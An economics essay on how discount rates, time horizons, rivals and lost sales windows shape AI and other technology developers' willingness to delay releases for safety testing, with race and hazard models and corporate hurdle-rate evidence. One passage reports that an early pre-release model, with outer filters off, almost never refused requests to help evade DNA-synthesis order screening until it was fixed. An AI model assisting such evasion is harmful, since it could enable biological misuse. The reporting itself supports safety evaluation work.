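# Discount Rates and Impatience as the Price of Safety Delay in Technology Races

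## Discounting, horizons and safety work that takes time

A discount rate is the yearly or monthly rate at which a person, a firm or a government marks down a payoff because it comes later. Economists use it to compare benefits that arrive at different dates. Discounting matters for the safety of new technology because much safety work takes time. A drug company that runs one more trial, or an AI developer that tests a model for another month, sells its product later, and the more it discounts the future, the more value it loses by waiting. A developer that waits may also lose its lead to a rival that does not.

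In AI, the issue became practical in 2026. That September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Other heads of American AI companies soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*), and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in the same spirit. Later that month OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company had already paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

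### What a month's wait costs

At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a payoff of $110 that arrives in a year is worth $100 today. The discount factor is the fraction of its value a payoff keeps when it arrives one period later. For a year it is 1/1.10, or about 0.91. The monthly factor is the twelfth root of the yearly factor, about 0.992, and the weekly factor is the 52nd root, about 0.998. So the payoff loses about 0.8 percent of its value per month of delay and about 0.2 percent per week.

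For a product worth $10 billion to its maker, a week's delay at that rate costs about $18 million, or 0.18 percent of the product's value. Even at 30 percent a year, the weekly loss is about half a percent. These figures assume that the revenue arrives later but in full. If some sales are lost permanently, the loss can be far larger and depends little on the discount rate.

### Why safety work takes calendar time

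A safety delay is the calendar time that a developer adds before release or further development to do testing or safety research, as distinct from the money that work costs. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) includes a model of release timing in which evaluation and safety work are part of the fixed cost of each new version. In that model, a higher fixed cost leads a firm to release less often and in larger steps. But spending more money cannot always shorten a delay, because some of the work has to happen in order.

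The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, followed this order. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates. SecureBio, an independent group that tests AI models for their potential to aid biological misuse, got access on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings on 30 October. One of its tests asks a model to help evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. With the outer safety filters switched off, an early version of the new model refused only 2.1 percent of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and after the fix the model refused every request on the test. The final report followed on 13 November and the public release on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first got access. More testers might have shortened the first four days, but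 they could not have retested the fix before OpenAI had made it.

The whole wait for a new flagship was of the same order. OpenAI had planned an October launch for the model it held back (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), so its customers waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned.

Some dangers take longer to surface. TechBriefly (2025), relaying a Financial Times report, said that testers who had six months with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, found concerning capabilities only after two months. Testers of later models told the newspaper that they got "just days". Not every outside group had so little time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the access times that developers and evaluators had disclosed, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The evaluator METR spent about three weeks each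 on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, while the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most such evaluations.

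Part of the shortage comes from how developers arrange the work. Outside testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and better access would let them do more in the same week. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, also wants outside testing to happen during training, since a misaligned model could already do harm then. Testing during training also adds less delay at the end, though the results may lead developers to stop training.

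Staged release also takes time, because some failures appear only when people use the system. A developer opens a system to a small group, watches for trouble, and widens access as its confidence grows. How long it holds the system back depends on the cost of waiting. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) presents a game-theoretic model of AI release in which a lab commits to a window for holding a system back. The lab's best window shrinks in steps as delay becomes more costly, and it is longer when the jump in capability is bigger.

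Some safety research needs time to mature. If a lab needs a method for monitoring its models that nobody has invented yet, doubling the staff will not halve the wait. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this constraint in its model of AI development. Half of the normal growth in safety knowledge comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power. The other half depends on computing power, with diminishing returns, so a lab that quadruples the share of its computing power devoted to safety learns only 1.5 times as fast. These figures are illustrative assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a lab cannot get most of the benefit of a year's safety research by spending more in a month.

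### Races and the chance of disaster

A race model is a simplified mathematical account of developers competing to build a technology first. Each developer chooses how fast to go, and there is a prize for winning. Models that deal with safety add a chance of disaster that depends on how fast the developers go.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to develop their capability, from zero to a maximum speed. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does. Safety research advances on its own at a steady pace, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety research can support. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding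 capability to the level safety research can support.

Such models usually express the chance of disaster as a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H. Gan's example is a hazard of 1 percent a month, which gives H = 0.12 over a year. The probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent in this example. It is less than 12 percent because a disaster can happen in a given month only if none has happened before. The difference between H and the probability is negligible when H is small but matters when H is large. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75 percent, and no finite cumulative hazard brings the probability to 100 percent.

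Hazard and discounting can share one formula. In Gan's model a lab's payoff is the product of three terms:

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (p × prize + B)

The first term is the chance that everyone gets through without a disaster. The second is the discount factor for the whole wait, where r is the discount rate and T is the date when the lab reaches its goal. In the third, p is the lab's chance of winning the prize, and B is what it keeps whether it wins or not.

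A delay can change all three terms. It always shrinks the discounting term, and it lowers the chance of winning the prize unless rivals also wait. The delay is usually worthwhile only if the survival term improves, and it may not. A lab that slows down with a dangerous system already in use spends more months exposed to it, and in Gan's calibrated model, waiting would make a disaster more likely if nothing were learned from safety research. For a developer with no rivals, a month of testing that lowers H by 0.01 raises the expected payoff by about 1 percent, slightly more than the 0.8 percent lost to a month's discounting at 10 percent a year.

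### Four things called impatience

People call a developer impatient when it will not wait, whatever the reason. At least four different reasons go by that name.

*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) defines **time preference** as a preference for immediate utility over delayed utility. A founder has a time preference if they would rather see the finished machine this year than next, even if next year's machine were certain to arrive and just as good.

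**A high required return** comes from lenders and shareholders, who could invest elsewhere and so demand a return from the firm, called its cost of capital. Firms often demand an even higher return from their own projects. Even if managers are patient, a project that pays off later must pay off more to get funded.

A short horizon works differently from a steady discount rate. A horizon is the span of time beyond which an actor gives outcomes little or no weight. Suppose a manager will leave in twelve months and cares only about what happens before then. If the product is due in month ten, one month of extra testing doesn't reduce the payoff's value to this manager, but three months would eliminate it by moving the payoff to month thirteen. A steady discount rate has no such cutoff. At 10 percent a year, each month of delay reduces the payoff's value by about 0.8 percent.

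**Fear of losing the prize to a rival or a deadline** doesn't require a preference for the present. In September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A government or company with a discount rate of zero could make the same argument. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that some frontier developer releases a comparable model every few weeks, so a month's delay can let a rival's product arrive first. A deadline has a similar effect even without a rival, if the selling season or contract ends on a fixed date.

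Only time preference and the required return are discount rates proper. One could object that this distinction is arbitrary, and economists have long used the term more loosely. Frederick and colleagues themselves use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including uncertainty. By their account, the economist John Rae listed several separate motives in 1834, among them self-restraint and the uncertainty of human life. In 1937, Paul Samuelson combined them all into one parameter, the discount rate, while calling the assumption behind his model "completely arbitrary". His model became standard anyway. Estimates of people's discount rates vary enormously from study to study, and Frederick and colleagues put part of the blame on the idea that one number can represent such different considerations.

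The same lumping can mislead about developers. Suppose a company would rather give up 5 percent of a product's value than wait four weeks. If discounting were the only reason, its discount rate would have to be about 95 percent a year, since 1/0.95 compounded over thirteen four-week periods is 1.95. Few investors demand a return that high from an established firm. A horizon or a rival would be a much more likely explanation, so an observer who recorded a 95 percent discount rate would be mislabeling a real unwillingness to wait.

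The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cheaper or more patient funding helps a developer that cannot wait because its money is expensive. A manager with a short horizon needs a longer contract, or pay that depends on how the product fares years later. Neither remedy does much about a rival, but a delay that everyone shares does. In Gan's contest, only the differences between arrival dates affect who wins, so if every lab arrives a month later, their chances stay the same and each loses only through discounting. A racing lab in that model requires a cut of 8.3 percentage points in cumulative hazard to justify one more month of delay. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of that and the contest for 7.5, although Gan set the strength of the contest to match an assumed racing speed. If real races are anything like that, a fund of very patient investors would hardly slow one down.

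At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, four weeks of testing reduces a product's present value by about 0.7 percent. Can such a short delay ever lose a developer enough that it refuses to wait? If so, does the loss come from the discount rate, from a time horizon, or from being beaten by a rival or missing a deadline?

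## How long a developer without rivals keeps testing

A developer with no rivals can't be overtaken, so it is the simplest case for asking whether a few weeks of testing are worth the delay. Suppose each month of testing makes its product more valuable, but by less than the month before. The developer has to decide when to stop testing and release the product.

### When one more month stops paying

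If the developer releases after t years of testing, the product is worth V(t) to it on the day of release. Seen from today, that is worth

e^(−rt) × V(t)

where r is the discount rate and the first factor is the discount factor, compounded continuously to keep the algebra simple.

One more month of testing raises V by some percentage and lowers the discount factor by about r/12. While the first percentage is bigger, the developer gains by testing on. It should release when the two are equal:

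V′(t) / V(t) = r

The left side is the proportional growth rate of the product's value. At a discount rate of 12 percent a year, the developer keeps testing as long as another month adds more than about 1 percent to that value.

Foresters have long faced the same problem in deciding when to fell a stand of trees, but they also have a reason to cut somewhat earlier, because felling frees the land for the next trees. Likewise, a developer has a reason to stop testing somewhat earlier if its testers and computers cannot start on the next version until they have finished with this one.

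Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, works out the rule for a single AI firm. Qi marks the paper "preliminary and incomplete", but this step is a standard result about the timing of innovations and doesn't depend on the paper's later claims about competition. In Qi's example, quality after t years is 1 − e^(−gt), where g is the speed at which testing and development improve the product, and the product's value is proportional to its quality. Quality climbs fast at first and then levels off towards 1. With this curve the rule becomes g·e^(−gt) / (1 − e^(−gt)) = r, and solving for t gives the release date:

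t = (1/g) × ln((g + r)/r)

If g = 2 a year, the product reaches 63 percent of its best possible quality in six months. A developer with a discount rate of 10 percent releases after about 1.5 years. At 30 percent it releases after 1.0 years, and at 100 percent after 0.55 years. Quality on the release date is g/(g + r), or 95, 87 and 67 percent respectively. Over the whole life of a project, the discount rate makes a large difference to how finished the product is at release.

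The discount rate makes much less difference to the loss from a short delay at the end. If a cautious board asks a developer with a 10 percent annual discount rate to wait one month beyond its best date, discounting reduces the payoff by 0.83 percent, but the product improves by 0.77 percent in the same month, so the net loss is less than a tenth of a percent. Even at a discount rate of 100 percent a year, the net loss is only about 0.9 percent. Both figures assume that the product keeps improving. If the developer has to freeze it while someone else examines it, as Qi assumes for a mandatory review, no improvement offsets the discounting.

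All of this counts only what the developer earns. A company has its own reasons to test, because unreliable products sell badly and cost money to repair. Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996), in *New Product Development*, give the example of General Electric, which had to recall and fix more than a million refrigerators after a new type of compressor failed in customers' homes.

The rule also requires the developer to know how fast its product is still improving, which it can only estimate from the tests so far. Software engineers often model the number of faults found in testing with the same curve Qi uses for quality. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, tried a release rule based on that curve on a published record of 397 faults. They assumed that a fault costs $100 to fix before release and $15,000 afterwards,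 and they refitted the curve as the faults came in. The rule first recommended release after 30,500 units of testing time, when the best time was about 79,400. Releasing at 30,500 would have cost 21 percent more than the minimum. Waiting until 51,000 would have cut the excess to under 0.3 percent, though nobody could have picked that time in advance. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that a developer should be wary of releasing at the first sign that few faults remain.

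### How much safer a month has to make the product

Testing may matter less for the product's quality than for preventing a disaster. Suppose that a disaster would wipe out the developer's entire payoff, and that the chance of one is p if it releases now. If it first tests for D years and repairs what it finds, the chance falls to p′. The delay pays when

(1 − p′) × e^(−rD) ≥ 1 − p

If the chance of disaster, p, is 10 percent, the discount rate is 15 percent a year and the delay is one month, the discount factor for the month is 0.9876. The delay is then worthwhile only if testing raises the chance of getting through safely from 0.90 to at least 0.90/0.9876, or 0.911. Testing must cut the chance of disaster by about 1.1 percentage points, or roughly a ninth.

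The condition is even simpler in terms of cumulative hazard, H, since the chance of getting through safely is e^(−H). The delay pays when

H − H′ ≥ rD

A developer's required safety gain is the smallest cut in cumulative hazard for which it would accept one more month of delay. If the developer has no rivals and a disaster would destroy its entire payoff, the required gain equals its monthly discount rate, which is 0.0083 at 10 percent a year, 0.0125 at 15 percent and 0.025 at 30 percent. A week of delay requires less than a quarter of the monthly gain.

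Testing cannot remove more danger than there is, so the possible gain depends on how dangerous the product is, even though the required gain does not. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, a developer that puts the chance of disaster below 1.2 percent will not wait a month even for a test certain to remove all the danger. It would wait a week for such a test if it put the chance above 0.3 percent. Two developers with the same discount rate can therefore disagree about whether to wait a month because one puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent and the other at 10 percent.

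Developers may well expect less harm to others than the rest of society does, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) assume in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a single developer can release its system to everyone immediately or test it first on a limited group, giving up some profit now for information. If the price users will pay exceeds the harm the developer expects to others, it releases to everyone immediately, however patient it is.

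The 1.1-point calculation also assumes that the developer can repair what it finds, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra's willingness to help evade DNA screening. Suppose instead that a test could only reveal that the product is too dangerous to release. The developer would earn nothing by keeping it off the market, but would also end up with nothing after a disaster. If it has nothing else to lose, it gains nothing from the test, and any delay leaves it worse off.

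### Shifted revenue and lost sales windows

The calculations above assume shifted revenue, which arrives later but in full. Revenue from many products doesn't shift this way. If a product's selling period ends on a fixed date, the product has a lost sales window, meaning that a developer that starts selling a month late never recovers that month's sales.

Say that a product will lead its market for six months, until a replacement arrives on a date that the developer cannot move. Sales are the same each month. A one-month delay then loses a sixth of them, or about 17 percent, whatever the discount rate. For shifted revenue to lose as much in a month, the discount rate would have to be 12 × ln(6/5), or about 220 percent a year. (That's with continuous compounding. As ordinary yearly interest it would be almost 800 percent.)

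The test-until rule can cover both cases. If sales bring in a steady income from the release at t until a fixed end date T, the developer should test until

V′(t) / V(t) = r / (1 − e^(−r(T − t)))

When the end date is very far off, the right side is r. When half a year is left, it is 200 percent a year for a developer that doesn't discount, 205 percent for one with a discount rate of 10 percent, and 215 percent for one with a rate of 30 percent. The table applies this to Qi's quality curve with g = 2.

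| Discount rate a year | Months of testing if sales never end | Months of testing if sales end one year after work begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 4.8 |
| 10% | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 12.2 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 6.6 | 4.1 |

Raising the discount rate from 10 to 30 percent shortens testing by six months with open-ended sales, but by only about four days with the fixed end date. Moving the end date would do far more to extend this developer's testing than giving it cheaper financing.

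Cohen and colleagues leave out discounting. In their model a new product has no value after a fixed date, and each day in development is a day of lost sales, so even a perfectly patient firm has a reason to hurry. In their example, the best time to launch is 3.7 periods after the start if the product has value for 10 periods, and 2.1 if it has value for 5. In both cases the firm still spends more than a third of the available time improving the product, so a fixed end date alone doesn't make testing a waste of money.

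A developer loses less by waiting if its older product is still selling. Cohen and colleagues find that a firm with a product to replace always launches later than one without, because it keeps earning in the meantime. In the six-month example, suppose the old product brings in 80 percent as much each month as the new one would. A month's delay then costs the firm only 20 percent of one month's sales of the new product, or about 3 percent of that product's total sales.

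In real technology markets, losses from delay seem to come more from missed market windows than from discounting. Cohen and colleagues cite a McKinsey study in which companies that shipped six months late lost an average of 33 percent of their after-tax profit. Six months of discounting at 10 percent a year would reduce the value of that profit by about 5 percent.

AI models have short selling periods too. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only about four months in 2025, too short to earn back what the company had spent on research in the four months before its launch. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median stay at the top of a capability index compiled by the research group Epoch AI is about seven weeks. If a model's time at the top were fixed to end seven weeks after its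 planned launch, each week of delay would remove a seventh of that time.

Assuming a fixed window is probably too pessimistic for the developer. OpenAI itself replaced GPT-5 as its flagship with GPT-5.2, and a company that delays one model can often delay the next as well, so some revenue is postponed rather than lost. Customers also keep paying for their subscriptions while they wait. But Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short time as flagship to competition, and a developer cannot move a rival's release date. A real delay would probably postpone some sales and lose others, and even a small share of lost sales can outweigh the discounting. If 95 percent of the revenue in the six-month example is only postponed and 5 percent is subject to the fixed window, the lost sales come to about 0.8 percent of the total, as much as a month's discounting at 10 percent a year.

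### When others bear part of the harm

A developer's loss from a disaster may be smaller or larger than its payoff from the product. A large company might survive with most of its business intact, while other people suffer most of the harm. Or it might lose more than the product was worth, because it has to pay damages or its other business collapses.

Let f be the developer's own loss in a disaster, as a multiple of the product's payoff. The delay now pays when (1 − fp′) × e^(−rD) is at least 1 − fp, so testing has to cut the chance of disaster by at least

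(e^(rD) − 1) × (1/f − p)

For the same month as before, at 15 percent a year and with a 10 percent chance of disaster, the results are as follows.

| Developer's loss, compared with the product's payoff | Cut in the chance of disaster that justifies one month |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 12.5 points (impossible) |
| One fifth | 6.2 points |
| Half | 2.4 points |
| All of it | 1.1 points |
| Five times | 0.13 points |

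The developer in the first row will not wait a month even for a test that makes its product perfectly safe. To justify the wait, the test would have to reduce the danger by 12.5 points, but the danger is only 10 points to begin with. An ordinary discount rate can rule out a short delay in this way when the developer loses little by waiting but its share of the benefit is even smaller. For everyone else, the benefit of the same delay could far outweigh the loss.

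Making the developer pay for the harm moves it down the table, but only up to the amount it can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes the incentives of people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they can cause. Courts can hold such a firm liable for all of the harm but can collect only what it has. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) applies the argument to AI and cites estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer with $1 trillion in assets could pay about 6 percent of that.

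Within those limits, a charge for harm has the most effect on impatient developers. Qi shows that a tax equal to the expected harm makes a single firm release later. If the harm equals the product's full potential value at zero quality and is proportional to the square of the remaining gap in quality, then under the quality curve above, the tax adds about two weeks of testing at a discount rate of 10 percent and about two months at 100 percent. The patient developer would release a nearly finished product even without the tax, so there is little harm to tax.

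It doesn't follow that a developer that bears only part of the harm always releases too early. It usually gets only part of the benefit too. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider a single developer whose product, if safe, gives consumers a benefit of C for every dollar of profit. If it is unsafe, it does harm D, of which the developer pays L. The developer's timing matches what is best for society when

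L = D / (1 + C)

If consumers gain as much as the developer earns, C is 1 and the developer should pay for half the harm. With full liability it would test too long, because it would pay for all the harm but receive only half the benefit. In a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, though, a trillion-dollar company could pay for 6 percent of the harm, which would be enough only if consumers gained about $15 for each dollar of its profit.

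Choi and colleagues also find a case in which patience shortens testing. Their model has two periods. The developer can release the product at once and withdraw it if it proves unsafe, or it can spend the first period testing and permanently lose that period's profit. If the tests catch every unsafe product, how much the developer values the second period doesn't affect its choice.

If the tests miss some dangers, however, the developer learns more from releasing the product than from testing it, and a patient developer cares more about using that knowledge later. Suppose a disaster would cost the developer nine times one period's profit and the tests catch three quarters of unsafe products. A developer that gives the second period half the weight of the first releases at once if the chance that the product is unsafe is below 11.3 percent. If it gives the second period nine tenths of the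 weight, that threshold rises to 12.5 percent. The difference is small, and it exists only because withdrawing the product stops the harm. A developer can't count on that if people have already downloaded the model, or if the disaster is over before anyone can react.

### When the value at stake grows during the wait

A developer loses less by waiting in a growing market, because a later release reaches more customers. If the market grows at a rate of a per year whether or not the developer has released, and sales have no end date, the developer should test until V′(t)/V(t) = r − a, since growth offsets part of the discount rate. At a discount rate of 15 percent and growth of 10 percent, a month's delay reduces the payoff by 0.4 percent, compared with 1.2 percent without growth. To justify that delay, testing must cut the chance of disaster by about 0.4 percentage points, instead of 1.1.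 On Qi's quality curve, the best testing time rises from 1.3 to 1.9 years.

AI revenue has grown much faster than that. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's revenue has tripled every year, a continuous growth rate of 110 percent. No established firm discounts at such a rate, so the formula implies that OpenAI should wait as long as the growth lasts. But OpenAI's revenue grew partly because it kept releasing better models. Only growth that would happen without the new product is a reason to hold it back, and such growth is hard to measure from outside the company.

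Sales growth reduces the cost of delay less when the selling period has a fixed end. If sales triple every year, the first of six months brings in 13 percent of the total, compared with 17 percent if sales are flat, so a month's delay still costs far more than discounting would.

A growing developer also has more to lose. Suppose its other business grows until it is worth as much as the new product, and a disaster would destroy both. The developer would then lose twice the product's payoff in a disaster, so a month's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of disaster by at least 0.5 percentage points, down from 1.1, with no change in the discount rate.

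## The discount rates that companies and investors use

The examples so far assumed discount rates from zero to 100 percent a year. Large companies use rates towards the lower end of that range. Before funding a project, a company usually compares the expected return with a hurdle rate, the minimum it will accept. Finance textbooks advise setting the hurdle rate equal to the cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders require, because any project that earns more than this makes the company more valuable. Most large companies set it several percentage points higher and leave it unchanged for years.

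### What managers tell analysts

Companies seldom publish their hurdle rates, but managers of listed firms sometimes mention them on quarterly calls with analysts. Gormsen and Huber collected these remarks for *Corporate Discount Rates* (2023), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. They searched about 400,000 transcripts from 2002 to 2021 for terms such as "hurdle rate" and "cost of capital". A team of research assistants then spent about two and a half years reading the 74,000 paragraphs the search found, with at least two people reading each one.

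The dataset includes a discount rate only if a manager gave it as the minimum return for an investment, which excludes returns that a firm only hoped for. Intuit, which makes accounting software, told analysts in early 2014 that its cost of capital was "about 9 or 9.5 percent" and its hurdle rate was 15 percent. The dataset records the cost of capital as 9.25 percent and the hurdle rate as stated.

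The data contain 2,740 discount rates from 1,284 firms and about as many estimates of the cost of capital. The average discount rate is 15.7 percent a year and the average cost of capital is 8.4 percent. The firms are larger than most listed companies but otherwise much like them. Managers have some reason to give honest figures, since analysts can compare them with later results and lawyers cite the calls in securities lawsuits. The figures are also consistent with how firms invest, as a discount rate one percentage point higher went with an investment rate 0.9 points lower over the following year.

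Much of the gap between 15.7 and 8.4 percent comes from how firms account for overhead. Many leave headquarters costs out of a project's forecast and require a higher return to cover them. In the 15 percent of cases where Gormsen and Huber could be certain that a firm had counted all its overhead, the average discount rate was 11.4 percent, three points above the average cost of capital. A month's delay reduces a product's value by 0.67 percent at a discount rate of 8.4 percent a year, 0.90 percent at 11.4 percent and 1.21 percent at 15.7 percent. Treating 15.7 percent as the shareholders' discount rate would therefore nearly double the estimate of what they lose from the delay.

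Firms are also very slow to adjust their discount rates when their cost of capital changes. Over periods of less than two years, a change in a firm's cost of capital had no measurable effect on its discount rate. Over three to four years, a one-point rise in the cost of capital was associated with a rise of about 0.25 points in the discount rate. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) put the response after twelve years or more at about 0.6 points. Ball, which makes drinks cans, still used a discount rate of 9 percent in 2015, although its cost of capital had fallen below 6 percent. In *Sticky Discount Rates*, Fukui, Gormsen and Huber found that when inflation and funding costs rose in the early 2020s, firms told analysts about the higher costs but barely changed their discount rates.

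Managers know they are doing this. Of those who explained a high or unchanging rate on a call, 59 percent argued that it showed investors a reliable strategy or a high return on their money. Firms with little competition kept the widest gaps, probably because no rival punished them for turning down good projects.

Cheap loans are therefore a slow way to make an established company more patient. If the cost of capital fell by two points for a firm with a 15 percent hurdle rate, its hurdle rate would be about 14.5 percent three or four years later. The firm would then estimate that a month's delay costs 1.12 percent of the product's value, down from 1.16 percent.

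### Why companies ask for more than their capital costs

Managers gave similar answers when researchers asked them directly. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) reports on a survey sent in autumn 1990 to the chief executives of the 1,000 largest US companies, 228 of whom sent usable replies. Their average hurdle rate was 12.2 percent after inflation, or roughly 17 percent before it. Since the 1920s, shares had returned about 7 percent a year after inflation and corporate bonds less than 2 percent. In a later Duke University survey of 306 finance executives, reported in CFO magazine (2017), the average hurdle rate was 13.6 percent and the average cost of capital was 10.6 percent.

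These companies may have reasons other than impatience for using high discount rates. Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016) tested one such explanation in *Why do firms use high discount rates?* They surveyed finance chiefs and matched 127 replies to the firms' public financial data, which let them calculate each firm's cost of capital. It averaged about 8 percent, while the discount rates averaged 15 percent. Yet nearly three quarters of the respondents said that the rate they used was their cost of capital, according to CFA Institute's *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* (2017).

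Among these firms, those with plenty of cash added the most to their cost of capital, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the additions. They were short of managers and skilled staff. A firm that puts its best engineer on a project returning 10 percent can't put her on one returning 25 percent next year, so it turns down the first project to keep her free for the second. In Jessica Love's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?* (2017), Jagannathan explains that cash-rich firms "have the flexibility to wait and take the best projects". A company that passes up a profit today in the hope of a bigger one later is being patient, even though its hurdle rate makes it look impatient.

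Staff shortages can't be the whole explanation. Gormsen and Huber measure financial constraints differently and find wider gaps at firms that have trouble raising money. Kinder Morgan, a pipeline company, told analysts in 2016 that it had set its hurdle rate at 15 percent because "we have a limited amount of capital". Other firms add a few points for risk. Poterba and Summers suggest that some managers raise the hurdle because they expect their staff to exaggerate a project's prospects.

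Whatever the motive, a high hurdle rate penalizes slow projects most. Suppose two projects cost $100 each and need the same staff. One pays $120 after a year and the other pays $200 after five years. At 8 percent, the slow project gains $36 in today's money and the quick one gains $11. At 15 percent, the quick project still gains $4, but the slow one loses about 60 cents. The firm may have set the higher rate only to save its engineers' time, but it now rejects the more valuable project because the money arrives later. Safety research that takes years to produce returns can be rejected for the same reason, unlike a month of testing.

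A hurdle rate may also be the wrong rate for deciding when to release a finished product, because the company has already spent the development money and no longer has to choose between projects. If outside testers need a month with the product and the engineers can start on something else, the delay costs shareholders a month's return at the cost of capital. If the engineers have to stay and fix what the testers find, the company also loses the other work they would have done, and a higher rate is a rough way to count that loss. An AI developer with few good engineers could therefore reasonably object more to a month of repairs than to a month of waiting.

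A single company may also use several hurdle rates. In the 1990 survey, the highest and lowest rates within a firm differed by 11 percentage points on average. The few chief executives who explained the difference said they set low rates for strategic projects, such as entering a new market or defending their share of an old one. If AI developers do the same, a flagship model would get one of the lowest rates in the company. Its developer might still refuse to delay it, for the same strategic reasons that led to the low rate.

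### Whether investors make managers short-sighted

People often complain that managers of listed companies chase the next quarter's earnings because shareholders do. Many economists used to doubt this, because if investors value a company by its long-run profits, the share price should fall when a manager sacrifices those profits.

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) showed that concern for the share price can lead managers to sacrifice long-run value even if investors are fully rational. Investors can't see a firm's long-run value, so they estimate it from current earnings. Managers can raise current earnings by giving up investments that would have paid more later, such as better customer service, without investors noticing. Investors expect this and mark down the earnings they see. But a manager who stopped would report lower earnings and get the same markdown,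 so the share price would fall. Managers therefore keep doing it, even though investors aren't fooled and the firm loses value.

In Stein's model, the return h that managers demand from such an investment is given by

1 + h = (1 + r)/(1 − s) × (1 + s × a/r)

Here r is the return that shareholders require, s is the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell at today's price, and a is the weight that investors put on current earnings when they forecast future ones. If managers will sell nothing, s is zero and h equals r. With r at 10 percent, s at 2 percent and a at 0.2, managers demand 16.7 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but a small interest in today's share price is enough to produce a gap as wide as those in the surveys.

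A month of safety testing is the sort of investment these managers would skimp on, because it postpones revenue and outsiders may not be able to tell what the company got in return. Published test results, like SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, should help outsiders judge that, but they may not solve the problem. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist point out in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* that, in models of this kind, managers can still underinvest when investors see exactly how much a firm invests, because investors don't know how much it should invest.

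Many finance executives admit to the behavior that Stein describes. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, surveyed 401 of them. To meet an earnings target, 80 percent would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent would delay a new project even at a small loss of value. The executives also considered a hypothetical project that would return 16 percent at a firm whose cost of capital was 12 percent. They put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent if the firm would still exactly meet analysts' forecast for the quarter, but at 59 percent if it would miss by ten cents a share.

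This kind of pressure leads companies to focus on results before the end of the current quarter, so the effect of a delay depends on when in the quarter the release was planned. Suppose a company's quarter ends on 31 March and it plans to release a product on 15 March. A three-week delay removes all of that product's sales from the quarter, even though discounting at 10 percent a year reduces the product's value by only about 0.5 percent. If the release were planned for early January, the same delay would leave most of the quarter's sales in place.

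Only about one in ten of the people approached replied to the survey, and Graham and colleagues warn that they measured beliefs, which may differ from actions. In the 1990 survey, 81 percent of chief executives said they had never turned down a profitable investment for fear of the stock market's reaction. Yet the same group said they would raise long-term investment by about 21 percent on average if the market valued it properly. Those answers are hard to reconcile, and Poterba and Summers advise caution about both.

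Comparing listed firms with private ones gives more direct evidence of what companies do. Private firms answer to fewer outside shareholders, and their owners often run them. Asker and colleagues used US data covering more than 400,000 firm-years from 2001 to 2011. Private firms invested substantially more than listed firms of similar size in the same industry, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities. But listed firms responded just as private firms did when their share prices didn't react to earnings news, so that their managers had nothing to gain from making earnings look better.

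Tax records suggest the opposite. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used a representative sample of all US corporations and found that listed and private firms invested about equally in physical capital, but listed firms spent roughly 50 percent more on research and development, relative to their assets, than similar private firms. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), found that firms shifted their investment towards research after listing and away from it after going private again.

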